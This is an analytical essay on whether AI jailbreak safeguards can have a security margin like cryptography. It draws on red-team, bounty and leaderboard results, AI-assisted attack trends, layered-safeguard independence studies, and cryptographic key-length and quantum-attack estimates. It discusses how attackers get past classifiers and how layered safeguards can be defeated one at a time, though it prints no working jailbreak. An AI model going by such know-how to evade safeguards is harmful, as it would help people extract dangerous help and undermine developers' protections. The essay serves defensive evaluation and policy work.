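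The Institute nevertheless broke every system it tested. The British government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, says that protection still varies across companies. The figures are a year old and predate Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

A 40-fold improvement is impressive, but 7 hours is still only a working day. In the previous section's worked example, an attacker with an unguarded model needed 20 days, and adding one more would deter very few people. A novice would presumably take longer than the Institute's experts, but only until somebody published the jailbreak. The extra hours matter more if the developer also patches quickly, since an attacker who loses the jailbreak every day has to spend another 7 hours on the next one.

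Davies also found that scores on capability tests accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resist jailbreaks (R² = 0.097). Davies concludes that safeguards improve because developers invest in them. A developer therefore cannot assume that next year's model will be harder to jailbreak just because it is more capable.

### Before and after release

Comparing a red team's result with what happened after release would show how well the result holds up, but developers rarely publish enough to make that possible. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-documented case, a set of classifiers that Anthropic built to block universal jailbreaks. In a private bounty, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours attacking a prototype, and nobody found a universal jailbreak.

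In February 2025 Anthropic let the public attack a newer version for a week. This version blocked far fewer harmless requests than the prototype, which had blocked too many to be practical. By Anthropic's estimate, 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours trying to get through eight levels of harmful questions. Four people completed all eight, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

Chance could explain the difference, though it is also possible that the private bounty made the safeguards look stronger than they were, or that the newer version was weaker. If a crowd like this finds a universal jailbreak on average once every 3,700 hours, it would find none in about 44% of 3,000-hour bounties. The 2026 bounty on Claude Fable 5 involved only about 1,000 hours, and at the same rate participants would find none about three times out of four. So that bounty alone is not good evidence that Anthropic's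 safeguards have improved since the public challenge.

Other evidence for improvement is somewhat better. Anthropic first used the classifiers in a product with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Later that year, FAR.AI reported in *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025) that it had found critical vulnerabilities in the safeguards of Opus 4 and GPT-5, and had worked with Anthropic and OpenAI to reduce the risks. By the summer of 2026, it could not find a universal jailbreak for the two companies' newer models using its leaderboard attacks. FAR.AI may have used stronger attacks in 2025, since the leaderboard leaves out the strongest methods. But Timm and colleagues, who know both sets of results, describe the current safeguards as much more robust than their predecessors.

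### What AI adds to attackers

So far the attackers have mostly been people, some using simple software. AI systems can take over more of the work as they improve, and the best-known measure of how fast that is happening comes from METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents. METR estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that this "time horizon" is doubling about every 3.6 months, or about tenfold a year. It was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours.

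The growth rate of METR's time horizons seems fairly solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons are less certain. If the human times were systematically off by as much as one person typically differs from another, a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere between about 12 and 62 hours.

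Most of METR's tasks involve software, and none measures jailbreaking. Unlike a program that a model is writing, a defender can ban the attacker's account or change the safeguards overnight to block the attacker's approach. Models are also weaker at work that is hard to check. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff asked models to design new AI evaluations and found none of them useful.

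An AI system trying to jailbreak a model can see at once whether the model refused, so it can keep adjusting its attempts, much as it would when debugging code. It is much harder to tell whether an answer about growing a pathogen is correct. AI may therefore become good at getting answers out of a model well before it can help a novice judge them.

The 50% success rate used in METR's time horizon is also the wrong threshold for assessing attackers, because an attacker can run many copies of a system and needs only one to succeed. The time horizon could therefore understate what an attacker with plenty of computing power can do.

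Experiments in which AI systems attack safeguards are more relevant than METR's trend. In one, Anthropic's automated red-teaming system matched the best human bounty entries. *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* (Panfilov et al., 2025) found that more capable models are better at jailbreaking other models, and that their success drops sharply when the target is more capable than the attacker.

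If that pattern holds, a model's safeguards will weaken as it ages, even if nobody publishes a jailbreak for it, because attackers will get access to more capable models. This need not conflict with Davies' finding that a model's capability hardly predicts its resistance to attack, because that finding came from tests by human experts, whose skill does not fall when the target model is more capable.

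### Do defenders keep up?

Developers usually get new AI systems before anyone else, so they can use them to attack their own safeguards and fix the weaknesses they find before release. Better tools for attackers therefore don't necessarily weaken safeguards overall, and some safeguards have become harder to break while AI was improving quickly. The Institute's 40-fold increase is one piece of evidence. METR's time horizon grows about threefold in six months, so defenders appear to have been well ahead for those models.

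That comparison is very crude, since one figure measures how long a person takes to find a jailbreak and the other measures the length of tasks an AI system can do. A 40-fold jump may also be hard to repeat, because it could come from adding a kind of safeguard that the earlier model lacked, such as a classifier, and a developer can introduce each kind only once.

FAR.AI's leaderboard shows more clearly what developers' effort can achieve. In the same month, with the same software, an attacker needed $58 on average to find a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 and would have needed more than $14,000 for Claude Fable 5, over 240 times as much. Timm and colleagues attribute the strongest results to more than a year of work on layered safeguards. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* adds that every weakness FAR.AI found belongs to a known class of attack for which defences already exist. Attackers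 needed no better tools to break Grok and Gemini, because their developers had not put enough of these defences in place.

Defenders have some disadvantages that better tools will not remove. They can patch only the attacks they know about, and only on models they still control. Their own safeguards can also hinder their work. FAR.AI's researchers used open-weight models to rate their list of harmful requests because proprietary models often refused. They had drafted the requests with a jailbroken DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Criminals can use jailbroken models too, and AI Frontiers reports that Russian cybercriminals have already used jailbreaks.

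Attackers can also choose which model to attack. If Grok 4.5 gives roughly the help an attacker needs, they have no reason to spend $14,000 trying to get it from Claude Fable 5. This complicates the uplift calculation, because help available elsewhere counts toward the risk that would exist without the developer's model. Even a developer with mediocre safeguards can therefore truthfully claim that its model adds little risk, as long as a rival's equally useful model has worse ones. That claim could become false as soon as the rival fixed its safeguards, even if the developer's model and the attackers' abilities stayed the same.

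## How do cryptographers allow for attackers who do not exist yet?

The red teams, auditors and bounty hunters described so far show what attackers can do today. Cryptographers have similar evidence, but they also deliberately leave a gap, called the security margin, between what the best known attack achieves and what would break the system in practice. This margin lets a bank keep the same encryption for decades while attackers' computers get faster. It protects well against attackers with more resources than today's, but much less well against someone who finds a new method of attack.

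### Counting in bits

The simplest attack on an encrypted message is to try every key. A key is a string of binary digits, or bits, so each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. DES, the encryption standard the US government published in 1977, had 56-bit keys, which gives about 72 million billion possibilities. A machine that tried a billion billion keys a second would finish in less than a tenth of a second.

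Cryptographers use the same scale for cleverer attacks. A system has n bits of security if the best known attack on it takes about 2ⁿ operations. For a good symmetric cipher, n is close to the length of the key. For RSA it is far lower, because there are much faster ways to factor a number than trying every possible factor. Barker, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility*, give the ratings that NIST uses, shown here with the time the same imaginary machine would need:

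| RSA key length | Bits of security | Operations | Time at a billion billion operations a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1024 bits | 80 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 14 days |
| 2048 bits | 112 | 5.2 × 10³³ | 165 million years |
| 3072 bits | about 128 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 11 trillion years |

The times are rough, since one operation of an attack can take a real computer many steps.

Going from 1024-bit to 2048-bit keys adds 32 bits of security, which multiplies the computing an attacker needs by 2³², or about 4.3 billion. Signing a message with the longer key takes only about six to eight times as much computing. Cryptographers can use huge margins because the margins add so little work for defenders.

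If attackers' computing power doubled every 18 months, they would need 48 years to make up those 32 bits. An attacker who can spend a thousand times more gains about 10 bits, as much as 15 years of that growth would add. A million people sharing the work gain about 20 bits, so both advantages together would add about 30 bits, still fewer than 32.

### Testing in the open

A rating in bits reflects only known attacks, so cryptographers want as many people as possible to look for others. They publish their designs in full, following the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs's 1883 principle that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Designs eventually leak, and replacing one in millions of devices can take years, whereas replacing a leaked key takes moments.

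When researchers can't break a full system, they attack weaker versions of it, and how far they get is another measure of the margin. AES-128, the most common symmetric cipher, scrambles data in ten rounds, and researchers have attacks on a seven-round version. According to *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026), the latest attack would still require the target to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ (about 4 × 10³¹) messages of the attacker's choosing.

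For RSA, the weaker versions are shorter numbers. The largest one anyone has publicly factored has 896 bits, according to *Is RSA broken?* (2026), an anonymous tracking site. The site estimates that a 2048-bit number would be about 35 billion times harder to factor, a margin of roughly 35 bits, and attributes this year's records to better engineering rather than new mathematics. People who still use 1024-bit keys can see the records approaching that length.

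### Strength levels that expire

NIST sets a minimum cryptographic strength for US government systems and raises it as attackers improve. When it first approved RSA for signatures in 2000, it required 1024-bit keys to provide at least 80 bits of security. In 2013 it raised the minimum to 2048-bit keys and 112 bits of security because factoring methods and computers had improved.

According to Barker and colleagues, NIST has projected since 2005 that everyone would need to move to 128 bits of security by 2031. A level of strength can therefore lapse on a date that users knew 26 years in advance, without anyone first having to prove that an attack has succeeded. This works only if attackers improve at about the expected rate.

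Cryptographers have already changed their plans because of quantum computers. NIST's draft timetable of November 2024 (reproduced by NAESB, an energy industry standards body) would have deprecated signature methods with 112-bit strength after 2030, meaning people could still use them but would have to accept some risk. The draft gave methods with 128 bits or more until 2035.

*Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) came out in its final version in October. NIST now deprecates RSA and elliptic curves at every approved key size after 2030 (Ivezic, *NIST IR 8547 Final*, 2026) and will disallow them after 2035 (EconoTimes, *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035*, 2026). Switching from 2048-bit to 3072-bit RSA still adds 16 bits of security strength, but it no longer extends the deadline.

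### How a better method removes bits

The 48-year figure assumes that attackers keep using the same method on faster machines. A better method can remove many years of margin on the day somebody publishes it.

This happened to SHA-1, a hash function, which condenses a file of any size into a short fingerprint. Finding two files with the same fingerprint should have taken about 2⁸⁰ operations. In 2005 Xiaoyun Wang, Yiqun Lisa Yin and Hongbo Yu found a way to do it in about 2⁶⁹. Their attack cut SHA-1's security by 11 bits, which means it took about 2,000 times less work. Improvements in computer speed alone would have taken more than 16 years to give attackers the same advantage. But 2⁶⁹ operations was still a lot of work, so users had time to switch to other hash functions. In 2006 NIST urged federal agencies to stop relying on new SHA-1 signatures by the end of 2010.

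Shor's algorithm is a much bigger jump, but nobody yet has a quantum computer that can run it on keys of a useful size. According to *Is RSA broken?*, the largest number anyone has factored with it on real quantum hardware is 21. So researchers estimate how large a quantum computer the attack would need and compare that with what engineers can build.

Cryptographers usually count physical qubits, the basic components of a quantum computer. Physical qubits make frequent errors, so the computer has to combine hundreds of them to make one logical qubit that is reliable enough for a long calculation.

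Gidney and Ekerå (2019) estimated in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours* that a quantum computer would need 20 million physical qubits to break 2048-bit RSA. Gidney (2025) lowered the estimate to under 1 million in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits*. Both papers assume the same hardware, including one error per thousand operations, so the reduction came entirely from better methods, mostly from combining three ideas published in 2023 and 2024.

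Elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects most cryptocurrencies and much web traffic, relies on a different mathematical problem. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, March 2026) estimated that fewer than 500,000 physical qubits could break a 256-bit elliptic-curve key. The team, most of whom work at Google, said this was nearly 20 times fewer than earlier estimates, but the earlier figure they cite, about 9 million, was for a different type of machine. By their measure of the total work involved, the improvement is roughly tenfold.

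| System | Bits of security against ordinary computers | Estimate | Physical qubits | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2048-bit RSA | 112 | Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | 20 million | 8 hours |
| 2048-bit RSA | 112 | Gidney, 2025 | under 1 million | under a week |
| 256-bit elliptic curve | 128 | Babbush and colleagues, 2026 | under 500,000 | about 20 minutes |

The RSA attack also became much slower, so the total amount of quantum computing hardly changed. Twenty million qubits for 8 hours is 160 million qubit-hours, and 1 million for a week is 168 million. The number of qubits still matters more than the total, because it determines how big a machine an attacker has to build. If the largest available machine doubled in size every 18 months, a 20-fold cut in the qubits needed would bring the first attack forward by about six and a half years.

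A margin in bits holds only for the kind of attack that cryptographers assumed when they calculated it, so the second column of the table would mislead anyone worried about quantum computers. *Post-Quantum Cryptography Update on NIST Standard/Guidelines* (Regenscheid, 2026) rates the 256-bit curve at 128 bits, the same as 3072-bit RSA. The curve is therefore about 65,000 times harder for an ordinary computer to break than 2048-bit RSA, but it looks easier for a quantum computer, requiring half the qubits and far less time.

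Longer keys barely help against Shor's algorithm. By Gidney's figures, going from 2048-bit to 3072-bit RSA roughly triples the number of resource-intensive operations, from 6.5 billion to 19 billion, and raises the logical qubits needed from 1,399 to 2,043. The same change multiplies the work of breaking the key on an ordinary computer by about 65,000. NIST therefore has little reason to give the longer keys a later deadline.

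### How far the estimates can fall

Some newer estimates are lower still, but they assume different hardware:

- An architecture called Pinnacle would break 2048-bit RSA with fewer than 100,000 superconducting qubits. Babbush and colleagues point out that it would take nearly a month and need connections between qubits that are much harder to build.
- Londe (2026), in *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits*, puts the figure for 2048-bit RSA at about 23,000 "cat qubits" running for three days. These are designed to make one of the two main kinds of error very rare, and the estimate assumes that this error hits a given qubit about once a century. If it happened once an hour, the attack would need about 45,000.
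- A Caltech estimate goes as low as 10,000 qubits made from single atoms, according to *A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum for TLS 1.3 Cryptographic Dependencies* (2026).

A published estimate of the resources an attack needs can fall because the attack improved or because the hardware assumptions became more optimistic. Only an improved attack definitely reduces the security margin. Gidney sees no way to cut the number of qubits needed to break RSA by another factor of ten under the hardware assumptions of the 2019 and 2025 papers. Gidney still supports retiring the vulnerable systems on NIST's draft schedule, explaining, "I prefer security to not be contingent on progress being slow."

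Quantum attacks on elliptic curves may have more room to improve than those on RSA, because researchers have studied them less. Published estimates may also lag behind what the best-informed people know. Babbush and colleagues kept the details of their attack secret, although their team had published such details before. They released a zero-knowledge proof, which lets others check their claim without seeing those details. In *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, Babbush and Neven (2026) urge other teams to do the same.

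Kerckhoffs's principle concerns secrecy about defences, so keeping an attack secret doesn't violate it. But the secrecy gained little time. By June 2026 other researchers had openly published a method that needed comparable resources for the central step, according to *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (2026). Babbush and colleagues had published the estimate itself because they feared that users who overestimated their "safety margin" would put off replacing vulnerable systems.

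### Reserves and hybrids

No practical increase in key length would make RSA safe from a large quantum computer. Cryptographers therefore also plan for an algorithm to fail completely, mainly by keeping other algorithms in reserve and using two at once.

A backup algorithm is useful only if a discovery that breaks the main algorithm is unlikely to break the backup too. NIST's main post-quantum standards are ML-KEM, for agreeing on keys, and ML-DSA, for signatures. Both rely on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions, so one discovery about lattices could weaken both. A third standard, SLH-DSA, relies on hash functions, and The Quantum Journal describes it as the backup for signatures. NIST is evaluating further algorithms as possible backups.

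Backup schemes can take up more space. The smallest SLH-DSA signature is 7,856 bytes, while an ML-DSA signature can be as small as 2,420. Backups can also come under attack before anyone needs them. In August 2026, Ghoshal, Ishai, Jain and Sun found a new way to distinguish random data from the public keys of Classic McEliece, a backup based on a different branch of mathematics. Keyfactor, a security company, sees no immediate effect on the scheme's security.

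A hybrid scheme uses two algorithms together. In a hybrid key exchange, two computers agree on one secret number with an elliptic-curve method and on another with ML-KEM. Each computer then feeds both numbers into a function that produces the final key. An eavesdropper who works out only one number cannot compute the key. For signatures, the receiver accepts a message only if it carries two valid signatures, one from each algorithm, so a forger has to break both algorithms.

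If two methods each had a 5% chance of failing in the next 20 years, and the failures were independent, the chance of losing both would be 0.25%. But the usual pairing combines an elliptic-curve method with ML-KEM, and the elliptic-curve method is expected to fail once someone has a large quantum computer. After that, only ML-KEM would protect users. Until then, the elliptic-curve method protects them if ML-KEM turns out to have a flaw that ordinary computers can exploit. Pairing two post-quantum methods based on different mathematics would offer protection for longer, but the combination would be slower or larger.

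Experts disagree about whether hybrids are worth the added complexity. In a message to NIST's public mailing list, *NISTIR 8647, Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards*, Bernstein (2024) wanted NIST to withdraw elliptic curves used on their own much sooner, but asked it to make clear that hybrids containing them could stay. Another participant objected that the extra complexity leads to bugs that attackers can exploit. The objection is serious, because two sound algorithms are no use if the code that combines them is faulty. According to Ivezic, NIST's final timetable at least confirms a route to official certification for hybrid key exchange.

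The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) published its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) in response to a new quantum attack on certain lattice problems that is still far from practical. The group advised users to choose the highest security level each application can support, combine schemes based on different mathematics, and build systems that can replace a scheme quickly. It also asked NIST and other standards bodies for more varied algorithms, "even at some cost in efficiency".

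### The fall of SIKE

SIKE was a post-quantum method for agreeing on keys, attractive because its keys were unusually small. It was based on a design David Jao and Luca De Feo published in 2011, and its developers entered it in NIST's competition in 2017. On 5 July 2022, NIST kept it as one of four candidates for further study.

Less than four weeks later, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of the Belgian university KU Leuven published an attack that recovered a SIKE key in about an hour. The attack ran on a single core of an ordinary processor, without a quantum computer.

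The developers had intended that version of SIKE to be about as hard to break as a 128-bit symmetric key. The largest version, intended to match a 256-bit key, took about 21 hours to break. Moving from the smallest version to the largest should have increased the attacker's work enormously, but it increased it only about 20-fold, so users who had cautiously chosen the largest parameters would have gained less than a day.

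A hybrid would have protected them much better. In 2019 Google and Cloudflare tried SIKE on real web traffic, but always together with an elliptic-curve method. Anyone who recorded that traffic still has to break the elliptic-curve method, which ordinary computers cannot do.

SIKE had survived five years in the competition, and the underlying design had survived eleven years of public study. Researchers had given some warning by breaking altered versions of the design from 2017 onward, but none of their attacks worked on SIKE itself. The failed attacks gave a good estimate of how much computation the known methods would need, but very little information about a method nobody had tried, even though the theorem it needed had been published in 1997. Earlier in 2022, in February, Ward Beullens had also broken Rainbow, one of the finalists for signatures, in a weekend on a laptop.

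Bits of security measure how much computation the best known attack needs, not the probability that a system will hold. Laplace's rule of succession gives a crude estimate of that probability. If something has not happened in n years, the rule puts the chance that it happens in the next year at 1 in n + 2. The chance of a break comes to 1 in 13 for SIKE in 2022, after eleven years without one, and about 1 in 51 today for RSA, which has been public since 1977. Both are far larger than 1 in 2¹²⁸, the chance of guessing a 128-bit key at the first attempt.

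The rule treats all years alike, which is probably unfair to RSA, since far more people have tried to break it than tried to break SIKE. Researchers using AI tools may also find more in one year than earlier researchers found in many. On 3 December 2026, NIST (2026) said it remained confident in its post-quantum standards, but called it "both prudent and urgent" to re-evaluate projections because analytic tools are advancing so quickly.

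How strongly a failed attack suggests that a system is secure depends on who tried, for how long and with what ideas, but researchers rarely publish their failures. CIRG has asked AI companies to report what they tried against each system, which systems resisted, and how much effort they put in. Users could then distinguish systems that had survived many kinds of attack from those that few people had seriously tried to break.

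## Can an AI safeguard have a security margin?

To give a safeguard a security margin, a developer would have to measure the effort needed to break it, then raise that effort well beyond what likely attackers can manage. Cryptographers do this by counting the operations an attack needs and choosing a longer key. Testers can roughly estimate the effort needed to attack an AI safeguard, but nobody has found a setting that increases it as predictably as key length does.

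### What to count

Expert time is the most useful unit for a safety case because Clymer and colleagues' proposed risk calculation depends on how long attackers spend evading safeguards. It also captures large differences in how hard safeguards are to break. Davies reports that finding jailbreaks took 5 hours for biological misuse but 10 minutes for other harmful requests, and that open-weight models were 15 times easier to break than hosted ones.

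But some attackers achieve far more in an hour than others. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) compares four versions of Anthropic's classifiers, which testers attacked using eight questions about weapons of mass destruction. For one version, bounty participants found no jailbreak that got the model to answer all eight in about as much detail as an unguarded model would. Experts outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for that version, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

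Queries are easier to count than hours because the developer's computers log every query. Cunningham and colleagues count an attack as a serious vulnerability if it gets the model to answer more than five of the eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| Version | Queries by testers | Serious vulnerabilities | Queries per vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 53,000 |
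| One classifier that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 113,000 |
| A cheap classifier that passes suspicious cases to a better one | 569,000 | 5 | 114,000 |
| The same, with a check on the model's internal activity | 198,000 | 1 | 198,000 |

Testers made 3.7 times as many queries per vulnerability found in the last version as in the first, a gain of just under two bits in cryptographers' terms. Even this gain is uncertain, because they found only one vulnerability in the last version. At the first version's rate, they would have expected to find between three and four, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none.

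Pricing attacks in dollars lets people compare ones that use different mixes of labour and computing. Timm and colleagues at FAR.AI calculate the cost as roughly the price of one query, times the number of candidate jailbreaks tried, times the number of queries used to test each. The cost depends heavily on the attacker's method. An attacker who first screens candidates on eight requests, as FAR.AI did, pays $164 to jailbreak Grok 4.5 in a typical field, compared with $925 for one who tests every candidate in full.

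FAR.AI reports two costs for a universal hacking jailbreak on Grok 4.5. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* gives $24, and the technical report's table for the careful attacker gives $206. The lower figure is total spending divided by the number of jailbreaks found. The higher one includes the cost of confirming that a jailbreak is reliable, and counts near-copies of one jailbreak as little more than a single discovery. Both are reasonable, but a developer who based a safety case on the cost of an attack would need to specify which figure it meant.

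*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) measures an attacker's effort in computer operations. The idea comes from cryptography, where the "work factor" is the effort needed to break a system. Operations are the closest unit to cryptography's bits of security because they don't change with wages or chip prices. However, they leave out human skill. They also fit hosted models poorly, because the developer's computers do much of the work while the attacker pays a fee.

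### Looking for a key length

Doubling the length of an RSA key multiplies an attacker's work by billions but adds little to the user's. AI developers would like a way to strengthen safeguards that has a similar effect, and increasing model size is an obvious thing to try.

Ehghaghi and colleagues compared two models from the same family, one with 7 billion parameters and one with half a billion. The larger model took 20 times as much computing to break with a computationally demanding attack, but only 2.8 times as much with a less demanding one. An attacker who can choose will use the less demanding attack, so a 14-fold increase in size less than tripled the computing needed to break the model. Part of that increase came from the larger model needing more computing for each reply.

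Extra safety training can make a model easier to attack. When the same researchers tested successive training stages of another model, Tulu 3, the low-compute attack broke the final version with about half the computing it needed for an earlier one.

The most thorough study of computing power for both attack and defense is *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, by Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024). They mostly tested classifiers, where a wrong answer is unambiguous. Size alone did not reliably make a model harder to attack. On a spam-detection task, one model was more than 50 times larger than another and still easier to attack.

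Training the classifiers on attacks worked much better, cutting attackers' success rate on several tasks from over 90% to under 20% in five rounds. But at every model size, doubling the computing used for this training less than doubled the computing an attacker needed. Defenders only have to train once, though, while attackers in this experiment had to repeat their computation for every input. Larger models also did better, and Howe and colleagues think defence could eventually take less computing than attack if that trend continues.

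*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) reanalysed public data on classifiers from one of the same model families. The computing needed to push attackers' success rate below 10% grew roughly as the 0.6th power of model size, so a model ten times larger needed about four times as much. This is encouraging because the computing needed to train the model grows faster. But a safeguard that fails one time in ten has no security margin against an attacker who can try repeatedly.

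Canale concludes that nobody has a scaling law for alignment comparable to the ones that predict capability. The earlier jailbreak studies Canale collects had mixed results. One found that larger models were easier to break, another found that some larger models were harder to red-team, and a third found no relation to size between 7 and 70 billion parameters.

A developer can also let a model use more compute on each answer without retraining it. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that this made two early OpenAI reasoning models more resistant to many attacks, with some exceptions. Timm and colleagues also say that higher reasoning levels generally make models harder to jailbreak.

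But the benefit depends on the rest of the system. Wu and Xiang (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found that extra reasoning made models less robust when attackers could see the reasoning steps. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025), which tested models that process images as well as text, found little or no benefit in models that had no robustness to begin with, so extra reasoning may help only safeguards that are already somewhat robust.

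A classifier's threshold, the score at which it blocks an answer, is even easier to change. A stricter threshold stops more attacks but also more harmless requests. Anthropic's first classifiers refused 0.38% of ordinary traffic, and Cunningham and colleagues say this limited their use. The newest version refuses 0.05% and needs only 3.5% as much computing as the version in the table's first row. Anthropic could devote much more computing to classifiers, but it has no formula for how much harder an attack would then become.

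### Handicapping the safeguards

AI safeguards have no equivalent of a cryptographic key length, but developers can still build in some margin by testing them against a red team with advantages that real attackers lack. Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind suggest giving the team inside knowledge and loosened thresholds. A developer could also give it more time than an attacker is likely to spend.

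Giving a red team extra time helps account for patient attackers. A team of ten working for three months puts in as many hours as one attacker working for two and a half years. But if all ten have similar training and try similar ideas, they may learn little more than one of them would have alone. They may also miss a method that a newcomer would try on the first day.

A red team with inside knowledge of the safeguards can represent attackers who learn about them from a leak or by long trial and error. Cryptographers give everyone this knowledge from the start, so they do not count it as a margin. AI developers usually keep these details private, so knowing them gives the red team an advantage over outside attackers. That advantage disappears if the details get out, and it does not help testers anticipate an attacker with better tools.

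Testing a safeguard with loosened thresholds is the closest equivalent to cryptographers' attacks on ciphers with fewer rounds. Suppose a classifier normally blocks any answer that scores above 0.5 for harm, and the developer raises the limit to 0.7 for the test. If the red team still fails, the real system has some margin. But nobody knows how many hours of an attacker's work that 0.2 difference represents. The margin also doesn't help against an attack that disguises a harmful answer well enough to score 0.1, because the answer gets through at either setting.

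Shah and colleagues write that red teams can measure how hard it is to reach a dangerous ability, but acknowledge that relating this difficulty to overall risk needs more research. Clymer and colleagues add a different kind of margin, time. Their forecast has to allow for a sudden and total failure of the safeguards, so that the developer can still react if it has badly misjudged how hard the safeguards are to break.

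Developers who argue that a model lacks a dangerous ability can use another kind of margin. *Safety Cases* (2024) suggests testing the model on easier versions of a dangerous task. A model that fails even those is probably some way from managing the real one. This leaves room for someone to find better ways of drawing out the model's abilities than the testers used. The method doesn't help once the model has the ability and only safeguards prevent its misuse.

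### How long would a tenfold margin last?

Suppose a developer somehow knew that its safeguard cost ten times as much to break as any likely attacker could afford. If attackers' effective capacity then doubled every 3.6 months, the rate at which METR's time horizon is growing, the margin would last about a year:

> log₂(10) × 3.6 months ≈ 3.3 × 3.6 months ≈ 12 months

The answer depends heavily on the doubling time. The UK AI Security Institute found that AI performance in some areas was doubling every eight months, while the previous section used 18 months for ordinary computing power.

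| Margin | Doubling every 3.6 months | Every 8 months | Every 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1 year | 2.2 years | 5 years |
| 100 times | 2 years | 4.4 years | 10 years |
| 4.3 billion times (32 bits) | 10 years | 21 years | 48 years |

Even at the fastest rate of progress, attacks would take about ten years to use up the 32 bits that a longer key adds to RSA. The size of the margin therefore matters at least as much as the speed of progress, and AI developers have no easy way to get a margin that large.

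It would be a mistake to plan around the one-year figure, because METR's tasks mostly involve software, and jailbreaking may improve faster or slower. METR also measures how long a task an AI system can complete, not what completing it costs. If a jailbreak takes an expert 40 hours to find, an AI system with a 10-hour time horizon will rarely find it, so an attacker still has to pay the expert. After two more doublings, or about seven months, the system has a 40-hour horizon and succeeds about half the time. The price of the jailbreak might then drop suddenly from a week of an expert's wages to the cost of some computing, even though the system's ability improved smoothly.

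Publishing a jailbreak causes a much larger drop in the effort an attack requires. If a universal jailbreak takes a skilled person two 40-hour weeks to find and the next person five minutes to copy, the time required has fallen 960-fold. At METR's rate, attackers would need about three years to improve that much. Publication gives everyone the improvement on the same day, including people who could never have found the jailbreak themselves. *Security Stress Test* makes this point about DeepSeek-V4-Pro, noting that low-skill attackers can reuse one fixed piece of text on many requests.

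Once someone discovers a jailbreak, every user can bypass the model's safeguards with it. By contrast, someone who spends years finding one person's encryption key can read that person's messages but has to start again for the next person.

A bigger margin protects only indirectly against someone publishing a jailbreak. If there is a 10% chance each month that somebody publishes a universal jailbreak, the chance that it happens within a year is 72%, so a tenfold margin would probably disappear sooner than calculated. Making the safeguard harder to break should reduce the monthly chance, but no one has measured by how much. One person with unusual skill or luck is enough, and they may publish just for fun.

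### Do layers multiply?

Stacking safeguards looks like a better route to a large margin. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) shows that if ten safeguards each fail one time in ten, and fail independently, all ten will fail together once in ten billion times. Each layer would then add a little over three bits to the margin.

The calculation is wrong if the layers share a weakness. If two classifiers each miss 1% of attacks and their mistakes are independent, one attack in 10,000 gets past both. If a tenth of each classifier's misses come from the same blind spot, about one in 1,000 does. Adding eight more classifiers with that blind spot would barely change the result, and attackers who discovered it would use it in almost all their attacks.

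Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured whether safeguards that check an AI agent's actions before the agent carries them out miss dangerous actions independently of each other. Two AI judges each missed 10.5% of the dangerous actions. If their misses had been independent, the pair would have missed 1.1%, but it missed 5.2%. A set of fixed rules missed 13.4% on its own. Paired with one of the judges, it missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% that independence predicts.

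By Yang's measure, two AI judges were equivalent to between 1.2 and 1.6 independent layers, and one judge combined with the rule set was equivalent to between 1.8 and 2.1. A safeguard's score on its own was a poor predictor of how much it added to other safeguards. Extra rules cut the rule set's misses by a fifth but caught nothing that a panel of three judges had missed.

These results are fairly good news for developers who combine different kinds of safeguard. But Yang's tests didn't include attacks adapted to the safeguards, and Yang warns that someone who knew the rules could write an action that matched none of them. On another set of actions, where every safeguard missed most of the cases, the rules and judges failed together considerably more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

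*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) did test safeguards against attackers who knew what they faced, using seven safeguards on small, older open-weight models. On the main model, an AI classifier cut one attack's success rate from 74% to 3%, while five of the other six safeguards made no clear difference. A second kind of attack got past the same classifier 19% of the time with a thirtieth of the search budget. Where the data were good enough to tell, estimates based on the individual safeguards were also too optimistic about the whole stack. The stack wrongly refused 83% of harmless test prompts, compared with the 60% suggested by the separate results.

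The effort needed to defeat several layers can also add up instead of multiplying if attackers can defeat them one at a time. A lock with three ten-digit dials has 1,000 combinations, but if each dial clicks when it reaches the right digit, a thief needs at most 30 tries. An attacker who can tell which safeguard blocked an attempt has a similar advantage.

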